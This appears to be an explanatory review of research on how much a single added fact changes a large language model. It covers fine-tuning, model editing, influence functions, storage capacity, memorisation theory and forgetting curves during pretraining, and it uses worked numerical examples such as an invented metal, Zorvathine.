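# How much one added fact changes a large language model

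## What does it mean to add one fact to a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Training on very large collections of text leaves a good deal of factual knowledge in the network. For example, given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a model will usually continue with "Seattle". Some of this knowledge is wrong, and some goes out of date, so developers want ways to add single facts, such as a footballer's new club or the winner of a recent election, to a model that has already been trained. Researchers also add made-up facts, because they can be fairly sure that these were not already in the model and can then observe what else in the model changes.

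In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small openly available model, on made-up facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". Ordinary metals melt when heated, so the added sentence is the model's only source for this fact, and what the model has already learned about metals in general strongly contradicts it.

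### Weights, tokens and training steps

The weights of a model are the numbers that training adjusts, about four billion of them in Qwen3-4B. They sit in matrices, and the matrices sit in layers, 36 in this model according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 151,669 entries. An invented name like Zorvathine breaks into several pieces. At each position the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

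P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of "melts" lowers the total probability of the other tokens. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms.

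Training compares these probabilities with real text. For a text y that follows a prompt x, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ_t log P_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where θ stands for all the weights and y_t for the token at position t. The loss is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next. A gradient step works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers it: θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Usually a step averages the loss over a batch of many texts. Qwen3 went through about 36 trillion tokens during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Nothing in this procedure singles out facts. A step on the Zorvathine sentence makes "melts" more probable after those words by shifting weights that the model also uses for iron and for ice.

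Many experiments use a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed during training. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed adding to a weight matrix W the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A, and training only B and A. The layer then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. In OpenAI's GPT-3, a matrix of 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns has about 151 million entries. If B is two columns wide and A two rows high, training adjusts 49,152 numbers for that matrix, about 0.03% as many as W contains. After training, one can add BA to W and run the model as usual. Although training adjusts few numbers, BA has an entry for every entry of W, so adding it can change all 151 million.

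Researchers who study model editing usually reduce a fact to a triple of subject, relation and object, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write as (s, r, o) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The Zorvathine fact might become (Zorvathine, response to cooling, melting). This notation lets researchers generate thousands of tests, but it makes them less realistic, since the Zorvathine sentence also includes a temperature and the claim that Zorvathine is a metal. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) distinguish modifying a fact the model already holds, such as changing Lionel Messi's team from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, from injecting a new one. Adding the Zorvathine fact counts as an injection, though it conflicts with what the model has learned about metals in general.

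### Four ways of adding the fact

The simplest way to add a fact is to state it in the prompt, before the question. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the fact is gone once it is no longer in the prompt. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), calls this contextual memory and distinguishes it from parametric memory, which is stored in the weights, and external memory, which a system looks up in documents. Prompting provides a benchmark for the other methods. O'Neill and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-4B acceptably answered 4% of the questions about their invented facts, and 91% when the prompt contained the relevant fact.

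A fact can also be added during pretraining, in one text among very many. Each use of such a text in a gradient step is called an exposure. To study exposures under realistic conditions, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate states. They added passages about fictional entities, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to batches of 2,048 sequences. The other 2,047 sequences in the batch also contributed to the weight update.

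Fine-tuning applies the same kind of step to a model that has finished pretraining, using a small set of chosen texts. The fact is no longer trained alongside unrelated text unless the experimenter mixes some in. O'Neill and colleagues mostly used fine-tuning, training a new LoRA addition for each fact, with one example per step, and merging it into the weights before starting the next fact.

In a direct edit, the user supplies a triple instead of training texts, and an algorithm computes a change to chosen weights. In the method of Meng and colleagues, the algorithm finds an internal vector that represents the subject, searches for a second vector that leads the model to produce the new object, and then changes one matrix so that it maps the first vector to the second.

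### How much training counts as one fact

Studies of the effect of "one fact" use very different amounts of training. Chang and colleagues showed the model some passages once and others ten times, 100 steps apart. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, also studied single short texts, but each text took one of the eight places in the batch for 20 to 40 consecutive steps. A text that changes a model substantially when it fills an eighth of forty successive batches may have no detectable effect when it appears once among two thousand others. The two results don't contradict each other, because each measures the effect of a fact under a particular training schedule rather than the effect of the fact alone.

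Synthetic document fine-tuning is at the far end of the range. In this method, a second language model writes many documents built around the claim. For each implanted fact, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Qwen3-4B, on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. One of their claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers. All of them drew on a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and supporting reasons. Each "fact" is therefore closer to a set of related claims than to a triple. To try direct editing on the same material, they first had to break the description into single-sentence claims.

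Adding one fact can involve different wording even when the amount of training is the same. O'Neill and colleagues compared a statement repeated in two fixed formats with 24 varied examples: rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, consequences drawn from it, and contrasts with the common rule it breaks.

### Target, entailed and collateral effects

A target effect is a change in the model's answers to questions about the added fact itself. The easiest test, called efficacy in the editing literature, is whether the model completes the trained wording with the right object. A harder test uses paraphrases, such as "What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C?"

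An entailed effect is a change that should happen because it follows from the fact. O'Neill and colleagues asked how to make solid Zorvathine liquid (cool it), and whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while it held liquid nitrogen (no, the cold would melt it). Under strict grading, an answer had to give the conclusion that the question asked for. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that only restated the relevant fact, such as "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" for the vessel question. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones after training on the repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. Yet the repeated statement produced the larger net change in the weights over the same 24 steps, so the size of that change is a poor guide to how usable the new fact is.

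Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" for the whole set of changes that an edit requires. Its size varies a great deal. Moving Rome from Italy to France would also move the Colosseum and change the language spoken in Rome, while giving the musician Prince a new sibling would change far fewer other facts. It also isn't always clear which facts should change. Slocum and colleagues point out that if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of Earth's year might change or some further mechanism might preserve it, and the claim about gravity alone doesn't determine which. Tests can't cover every consequence, so Cohen and colleagues include only facts within two links of the edited subject or object.

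A collateral effect is a change that the added fact does not justify. Sun and colleagues trained models on a fanciful text that linked the colour vermilion with joy, and the models began to give vermilion as a colour of sand and of polluted water. The researchers call this priming, and they measure it by comparing the probability of the keyword (here, "vermilion") before and after training in contexts unrelated to the text.

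Priming measures the spread of only one word, so broader damage needs other measures. One is locality, or specificity, the degree to which unrelated answers stay the same. It depends heavily on which unrelated questions one asks. When Meng and colleagues inserted facts into GPT-2 XL by plain fine-tuning of one layer, accuracy on unrelated facts drawn from a large pool fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On a harder set of invented changes, they tested neighbours, which are subjects for which the old object is still true. For Zorvathine, a neighbour would be iron. The share of these tests in which the old object was more probable than the inserted one fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

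The flip rate is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong after an update. It measures losses that can be hidden in overall accuracy. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after an update 35 of those answers become wrong while 35 wrong answers become correct. Accuracy is still 70%, but the flip rate is 5%.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. A very high value means that the model can no longer write coherently, which locality tests can miss. A small local error barely changes perplexity. If the probability of one correct token in a 10,000-token text drops from 0.5 to 0.005, perplexity rises from 10 to about 10.005.

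### A change in probability and a change in answer

Most of these measures are based on the model's answers. Experiments on pretraining often measure the change in log-probability instead, and the two kinds of measure can give very different results. Suppose the prompt is "When cooled below −10 °C, Zorvathine" and the model's most likely next word is "hardens". The table shows what happens to "melts" under two possible updates, with the scores of all other words held fixed. The probability of "hardens" starts at 0.60 in the upper row and 0.55 in the lower row.

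| Probability of "melts" | Ratio | Gain in log-probability | Rise in the score z | Most probable word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 → 0.001 | 100 | 4.61 | 4.61 | "hardens" before and after |
| 0.45 → 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.40 | "hardens" before, "melts" after |

The hundredfold gain requires raising the score of "melts" more than eleven times as much as the shift from 0.45 to 0.55 does. Yet under greedy decoding, users would not notice the hundredfold gain, while the shift from 0.45 to 0.55 reverses the answer. Under sampling, the hundredfold gain would make "melts" appear once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a hundred thousand. Whether an effect is "small" therefore depends on the measure and on the model's starting probability. A fact to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability needs only a small change in score, while the fact about Zorvathine needs a much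 larger one. Chang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches facts through small gains in log-probability, which add up over many exposures until the model can state the fact.

Meng and colleagues used two definitions of a successful edit. On one benchmark, the new object had to become the model's top answer. On another, it only had to be more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit is meant to replace "hardens" with "melts", and the edited model gives "contracts" a probability of 0.40, "melts" 0.20 and "hardens" 0.15. The edit would meet the looser criterion, but the model's top answer would still be "contracts". GPT-2 XL met the looser criterion in 22.2% of cases even before it was edited.

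The gap between probability and answer also matters for forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into Qwen3-4B one after another. Among the facts they had trained as repeated statements, they then examined those on which the model now failed every question. A plain statement of such a fact had kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it gained when they first wrote it. However, they tested only one sentence per fact, and the result shows that a trace survived in the weights, not that anyone could recover a correct answer.

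## Why would one expect a single added fact to change little?

A large language model learns from trillions of tokens and stores what it learns in billions of weights, so one would expect a single added fact to change little. Three arguments support this. A single text is a tiny share of the training data (dilution), is weak evidence against what all the other texts imply (evidence), and takes up very little of the model's storage (capacity). Each argument depends on assumptions that an added fact can violate.

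### Dilution in the training data

Influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s, make the dilution argument precise. They estimate how a trained model would differ if its training data had included one more example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over n texts:

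J(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i L(z_i, θ)

Now add a text z to this average, multiplied by a small number ε. At the new minimum θ*(ε), the gradient of the whole expression is zero:

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes how steeply the average loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum in each direction. The new text counts as much as each old one when ε = 1/n, so

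θ_new − θ* ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

To estimate the change in an output, such as the log-probability of an answer, one multiplies this shift by the gradient of that output.

A model with a single weight illustrates the formula. Suppose the weight is fitted to 1,000 measurements, and the loss for each is half its squared distance from the weight. The best weight is the mean of the measurements, say 10. H is 1, and the gradient for a new measurement of 60 is 10 − 60 = −50, so the formula predicts a rise of 50/1,000 = 0.05. Recalculating the mean with the new measurement gives a rise of 0.04995.

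For a language model, n is far larger. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. A 500-token text makes up one part in 30 billion of that corpus. Ten thousand copies of it would make up only one part in three million.

However, the shift can be large even when 1/n is tiny, because H⁻¹ can be very large. Suppose that some weight affects the loss on only k of the n texts, and that each of these contributes a curvature c. The average loss then has curvature kc/n in that direction, and a new text with gradient g shifts the weight by an amount of size about g/(kc), which does not depend on n. In the measurement example, this corresponds to a table that keeps a separate mean for every metal. A second measurement of Zorvathine moves the Zorvathine entry halfway to the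 new value, however many billions of measurements of iron the table contains. A neural network would behave somewhat like such a table if different facts occupied nearly orthogonal directions in its weights, even though it has no separate weight for each metal.

The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Grosse and colleagues point out that neural networks usually have many equally good minima, and that developers stop training before reaching any of them. The researchers therefore estimated how the model would respond to the new text if a penalty kept its weights and outputs close to where training had left them. They expect this estimate to miss large reorganisations inside a network. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) write in *Under the Influence* that even exact retraining would not give a definite answer, because the effect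 of leaving out one example varies a great deal with chance differences between training runs.

Most importantly for added facts, the formula describes retraining on the whole corpus plus the new text. When someone fine-tunes a finished model on the fact alone, the loss no longer includes the other 30 billion texts. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) write one example's contribution to a training step as −η∇L, minus the learning rate times the gradient, which does not include the size of the corpus. The Pythia models they studied trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, so each sequence was about one part in 146 million of the run but one part in 1,024 of its batch. Most of the fine-tuning by O'Neill and colleagues used one example per step, which makes the text the entire batch. During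 pretraining, thousands of later steps on other texts can also undo much of what one step did, but no such steps follow fine-tuning on the fact alone.

### How unevenly texts influence a model

The figure of one part in 30 billion is an average, and a few texts could matter much more than the rest. Grosse and colleagues estimated the influence of training sequences, meaning how much one extra copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of a given completion. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the completion. Even the strongest sequences had modest effects. An influence of 0.1 multiplies the probability of the completion by about 1.1, and higher values were rare. For the eight completions whose distributions they plotted, no sequence reached 1, which would multiply the probability by 2.7. They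 concluded that the model had learned these completions from many sequences, though they searched only a fraction of the corpus and may have missed the most influential ones.

Answers to factual questions seem to depend more on individual documents than reasoning does. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical answers, using models with 7 and 35 billion weights. A document that influenced one calculation tended to influence others of the same kind, but each factual question had a mostly different set of influential documents. Single documents also had more influence on factual answers, relative to the information in the answer. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the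 smaller model, but only 30% for the larger one.

These scores are estimates, but retraining can check them. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, for which at least ten sentences mentioned both entities. For each fact the model had learned, they then removed every sentence that mentioned both entities and, except for very common entities, every sentence that mentioned only one. When they trained a second model on the remaining text, the share of correct facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

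This net change of 3.2 points is much smaller than the total turnover. The second model failed on 261 of the facts the first had known, or about 40%, and by the same figures it must have gained roughly 158 others. The researchers attribute such gains to competition between answers. For example, with Warsaw gone from the data, the model can correctly give Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the turnover may be chance, because they trained each model only once and the two runs used the data in different orders.

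Sindlinger and colleagues also looked at the ten sentences that an influence function ranked highest for each fact. Only 19% mentioned both of the fact's entities, while 66% mentioned just one. This is partly because their scoring favours very short sentences, but retraining experiments also indicate that models learn facts partly from texts that do not state them.

In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues went back to early points in OLMo 2's pretraining, just before the model learned certain facts. They replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, then repeated that stretch of training. Accuracy on these facts fell, but stayed between 31 and 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. The model failed to learn the facts at all only when they replaced every document that mentioned either the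 subject or the object, which was up to 44% of the data. When so many documents help the model learn the same fact, any single one matters little. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that such redundancy also makes it harder for attribution methods to find the responsible documents.

How much a text contributes to training also depends on when the model sees it and how hard it is to predict. Nishida and colleagues measured how far each example's update moved the weights towards their final values. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, the average contribution peaked after about 40,000 of the 143,000 steps. By the end, 8–10% of examples moved the weights away from their final values, compared with at most about 1% for most of the first half. In the middle of training, the hardest fifth of texts to predict supplied about 25% of the total contribution,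 and the easiest fifth about 15%. Moving the weights is not the same as learning a fact, but these differences show that 1/n poorly describes what an individual text does during training.

### One text as evidence

In the evidence argument, the model is like a person weighing testimony. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after a report equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the odds are a million to one against the claim that iron melts when cooled. A text with a likelihood ratio of ten shortens them to 100,000 to one. The claim is now ten times as probable, but its probability is still about 0.001%. Six independent texts with the same ratio would bring the odds to even, but six copies of one text would count as a single text.

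No existing evidence contradicts a claim about an unknown entity. Suppose a text names one of 200 cities as the birthplace of an invented person, and such texts are right 90% of the time. Before the text is read, the odds are 199 to one against any particular city. If the text is wrong, it could name any of 199 cities, so the chance that it wrongly names this one is 0.1/199. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ (0.1/199) = 1,791, and the odds become nine to one in favour. The number of cities cancels out, so the claim is exactly as credible as its source. The Zorvathine fact lies somewhere between the two cases, because no other source contradicts it but it breaks a general rule.

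Gradient descent need not behave like this. The loss measures how well the model predicts a text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose "melts" and "hardens" are the only possible next words, and training adjusts their scores z directly. A step on a text that contains "melts" raises the score of "melts" by η(1 − p), where p is its current probability, and lowers the score of "hardens" by the same amount, so the step is larger when "melts" is less probable. If the odds start at a million to one against "melts" and η is 1, "melts" overtakes "hardens" on the eighth step. Bayes' rule would leave the odds at 100,000 to one, because all eight steps used the same text. Real training changes shared weights at a much lower learning rate, so the number of steps is specific to this example, but the ordinary loss does not give a text less weight when it is repeated.

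Training on the whole corpus is closer to weighing evidence than fine-tuning on the new text alone. If a million texts continue a phrase with "hardens" and one continues it with "melts", the total loss is lowest when the model gives "melts" a probability of about one in a million. This amounts to counting texts, regardless of their reliability unless the model has learned to tell reliable contexts from unreliable ones. Fine-tuning on the new text alone leaves the million contrary texts out of the loss. They can then affect the outcome only through their earlier effect on the weights, so experiments are needed to find out how much a claim's plausibility matters.

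### The capacity of the weights

Information theory measures the information in a fact by the number of alternatives it rules out. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies whose details they drew at random from lists of known length. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so it contained log₂(67,200) ≈ 16 bits. A birth city, one of 200, contained 7.6 bits. All of one person's attributes together contained about 47 bits.

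Estimates of how much a model can store vary with the material and the training:

| Source | Material | Bits per weight | Capacity of a model with 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 8 billion bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 4 billion bits |
| Morris and colleagues | random token sequences | 3.6 | 14.4 billion bits |
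| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.8 | 3.2 billion bits |

Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many bits a model must hold to reproduce the biographical facts as accurately as it did. Morris and colleagues used random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, and measured how much the trained model helped compress them. Storing the weights at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised their average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure using a version of Morris and colleagues' method, which suggests that no single constant applies to all models and data. That figure is also only what the models were observed to store, and they might have stored more under other conditions.

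By any of these estimates, one fact takes up a tiny share of a model's capacity. If the name Zorvathine breaks into four tokens from a vocabulary of 151,669, it contains at most 69 bits. Allowing about 30 more for the rest of the fact brings the total to about 100 bits. A model with 4 billion weights can hold about 80 million times that much at 2 bits per weight, or 32 million times at 0.8 bits.

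A trained model may not have room to spare. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights could store 28.8 billion bits. Its training data amounted to 30 billion texts of 500 tokens, so even if it used all of that capacity to memorise individual texts, it would have less than one bit for each. Morris and colleagues derived a formula that predicts how well one can tell from a model's loss whether it trained on a particular text. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, the formula predicts results no better than chance on an average text.

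Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did somewhat better with a test that takes more compute because it compares the model with many reference models trained for the purpose. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their test scored below 0.7 in practical settings. The average text apparently leaves only a faint trace in the model.

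A model may also have the capacity to store a given fact and still not store it. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk text with every useful one, models with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the junk reduced it by a factor of only 1.3.

Finally, the argument is about how many bits a fact needs, but the fact's side effects depend on how training writes it into the weights. Gradient descent does not search for the most compact way to store 100 bits. Even a small LoRA addition can change a whole weight matrix, which could affect all the other facts that depend on that matrix.

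### When a fact has only one source

The main counter-argument comes from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers classification problems in which the data come from many subpopulations, for example photographs of different bird species from different angles. Many subpopulations are rare, and some appear in the training data only once. If the rest of the data does not reveal the label of such a singleton, the learner has to memorise it to get that subpopulation right. Feldman defines the memorisation of example i, with input x_i and label y_i, as

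mem(i) = P(model trained on all the data answers y_i) − P(model trained without example i answers y_i)

where both models receive the input x_i. A value near 1 means that this one example decides the answer.

A learner cannot safely ignore singletons, because it cannot tell from a single sample how common the subpopulation is. Some singletons come from subpopulations so rare that they will hardly ever appear again, but others come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, which are likely to matter later. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 samples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are singletons. Each one that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, and a learner that fits none of them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible learner.

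The theory agrees with the evidence argument about facts that have many sources. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner can infer the right label from them and doesn't need to memorise the wrong one. It should memorise the error when the mislabelled example is the only one of its kind, because it has no other evidence about the label. The questions about Zorvathine form a subpopulation whose only sample is the added text. The n also cancels out of the influence formula in this case, because hardly any other text constrains the answer.

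Feldman's result describes what a learner must do to be accurate, which a language model may not manage. He assumes that a correct prediction on the training example carries over to the rest of its subpopulation, but a model that has memorised one sentence about Zorvathine may still fail on a paraphrase. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites results on images and text as support for the theory, but says it is unclear how well it applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

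In practice, language models often learn rare facts poorly. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that they struggle to recall knowledge that appears less often in their pretraining data. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model got only about a fifth of its facts right under three different wordings, even though at least ten sentences mentioned both entities of each fact. If a fact has only one source, that source determines the model's answer only if the model learns from it, and one exposure may not be enough.

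If the model does learn the fact, some of its answers can change a lot even though its average performance barely changes. In Feldman's example, fitting one more singleton lowers the overall error by about one part in 100,000, but it can turn the answers for an entire subpopulation from wrong to right. Similarly, if ten of a million test questions are about Zorvathine, learning the fact could correct all ten answers and raise overall accuracy by just 0.001 percentage points.

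## What does one exposure to a fact do during pretraining?

Even if one exposure to a fact is rarely enough for a model to state it, the exposure may still have a smaller effect. Chang and colleagues looked for this effect by checking the model's probabilities after every training step. They found that a fact becomes more probable soon after the model trains on it, but later training on other text gradually removes the gain.

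### Invented passages in OLMo

For the experiment, GPT-4 wrote 120 passages in the style of Wikipedia articles. The one about the fortieth government of Mars has about twenty sentences and repeats the names of its two leaders throughout, so a model that sees a passage once sees many related statements.

The researchers took versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, each after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. They resumed training with the original data and the original state of the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes). Over the first 1,000 steps, forty added passages appeared once, another forty appeared ten times word for word, and the last forty appeared ten times in different wordings. The researchers then trained each model on ordinary text for 1,500 more steps. Since each group contained different passages,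 small differences between the groups could come from the passages themselves.

Each passage had a test of fifteen unfinished sentences for the model to complete. Five came directly from the passage, five were rewordings of those, and five required the model to combine several statements. In a sentence of the last kind, the missing ending might be the moon with which the Martian government had reached a historic agreement (Deimos). Some of the missing endings were ordinary phrases such as "Mars' inhabitants", which a model could become more likely to produce without learning much about the government.

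### The immediate gain

Chang and colleagues define the effectivity of an exposure as

E = ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)

where ℓ is the log-probability of the correct ending, "before" is the moment just before the exposure, and "peak" is the highest value in the next 50 steps. The peak comes later than the exposure because the optimiser moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. Each step keeps 90% of the old average, so after 50 steps a batch contributes only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its original share.

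The log-probability rose distinctly after every exposure, most for sentences copied from the passage, less for rewordings and least for questions that combined statements. The first exposure had the largest effect, and later ones had roughly equal effects. The gain is defined by the highest of 50 fluctuating values, which would usually exceed the starting value even if the model had learned nothing, so it is probably somewhat overstated. The effect is still real, because the averaged curves also show a clear jump at each exposure.

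The model with 7 billion weights gained more per exposure than the one with 1 billion. But the model gained about as much per exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining as after 170 billion. The learning rate had fallen by almost two thirds between those points, which could have hidden an improvement, but Chang and colleagues found no significant improvement at a constant learning rate either. They suggest that longer pretraining helps mainly because it exposes the model to more facts more often.

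### A worked forgetting curve

To measure what remains of the gain, the researchers define retainability t steps after the last peak as

R(t) = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the whole gain has gone. Plotted against the logarithm of t, it falls along a nearly straight line:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

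The slope a is the decay constant. For the larger model it was between 0.14 and 0.26, depending on the stage of pretraining, the type of question and whether the passages were reworded. These values are for passages the model had seen ten times. Chang and colleagues do not report a decay constant for passages shown once.

The paper also does not state the base of the logarithm, but the points where its fitted lines reach zero imply base 10. For exact sentences from repeated passages, the line for the larger model at 500 billion tokens reaches zero at a "log(Tokens)" of 11.02. With natural logarithms that would be 61,000 tokens, far less than a single batch of 4.2 million. In base 10 it is about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The decay constant is 0.25, and 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000) = 1.10, so the line is close to 1 at one step after the peak, as it should be. The same calculation with a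 natural logarithm gives 2.5.

The curve for this case is therefore R(t) ≈ 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000/t):

| Steps after the last peak | Tokens of other text | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 million | 85% |
| 100 | 420 million | 60% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 35% |
| 1,500 | 6.3 billion | 31% |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 10% |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | 0% |

Each tenfold increase in time erases another 25% of the original gain. Suppose the exposures made an answer 2.7 times as probable, a gain of 1 in log-probability. After 1,000 steps, the answer would still be 1.4 times as probable as at the start, and after 10,000 steps it would be 1.1 times as probable.

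The last two rows are extrapolations, because the measurements stop about 1,500 steps after the final exposure. Chang and colleagues call the relationship a power law, but their formula is logarithmic, which changes the long-run prediction. A true power law that matched the table at 100 and 1,500 steps would leave about 15% of the gain at 25,000 steps and would never reach zero.

Repeating a passage word for word produced larger gains than rewording it, but the model also lost those gains faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups were at a similar level. With word-for-word repetition, the model forgot more slowly in the last stage of pretraining than in the middle stage (the decay constants for exact sentences were 0.20 and 0.25). The researchers attribute this to the lower learning rate in the last stage, since the difference disappeared when they held the rate constant.

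### How often a fact must recur

Chang and colleagues use the points where the lines reach zero to propose a learnability threshold. If a fact recurs at intervals longer than the threshold, the model loses the whole gain from one exposure before the next, and it never learns the fact, however long pretraining lasts. At shorter intervals, the gains accumulate until the model can state the fact. This would explain why models know popular facts much better than obscure ones.

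The threshold is hard to locate. For the larger model, the zero points range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. Over 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, a fact would need about 21 evenly spaced exposures at the lower figure and only one or two at the higher. The researchers caution that the real threshold may differ from these estimates and probably varies from fact to fact, for example with the number of related facts in the data.

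The curve also suggests that the threshold is gradual. Suppose every exposure produces the same gain, each gain fades along the curve in the table, and the gains add up. After long training, the total gain remaining just before a new exposure levels off. It is about 27 times the gain from one exposure for a fact that recurs every 100 steps, 2.4 times for one that recurs every 1,000 steps, and 0.12 times for one that recurs every 10,000 steps. If one exposure adds 0.2 to the log-probability, the first fact ends up about 200 times as probable as it was, the second 1.6 times and the third 1.03 times.

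On these assumptions, the model hardly learns the third fact, even though it is within the threshold. More training at the same frequency would not help, because the total stops growing once the oldest gains have faded completely. Real gains may not add up this simply, but Chang and colleagues found that the gain per exposure stays roughly constant after the first exposure.

Batch size also changes the threshold. When the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the decay constants rose to between 0.24 and 0.32. In the example above, the zero point fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Most of this 37-fold drop comes from the smaller number of tokens in each step, since the zero point fell only from 25,000 steps to about 11,000. The small-batch runs also started with a reset optimiser, which made the first steps unstable.

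### The stage of training at which the exposure comes

The earliest OLMo model in the experiment had already trained on about 170 billion tokens. An exposure near the very beginning of training may do much less, according to *How do language models learn facts?* by Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025). They trained small models, mostly with 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people. In the standard set-up, the model saw about 32 biographies of each of 64,000 people, put together from varied sentences. The tests used wordings the model had not seen for that person.

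Learning went through three phases. First, the model learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Then its performance stayed flat at the best level these statistics allow without information about individuals. Finally, it began to connect individual people with their attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needed for recall. Attention is the part of the network that determines which earlier tokens the model uses at each position. To predict a birthplace, the model has to use the person's name. Until it does, the training signal from the birthplace spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining the model from scratch with the attention patterns of a fully trained one,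 and the plateau disappeared. They conclude that the final model does not retain facts it was trained on before the end of the plateau.

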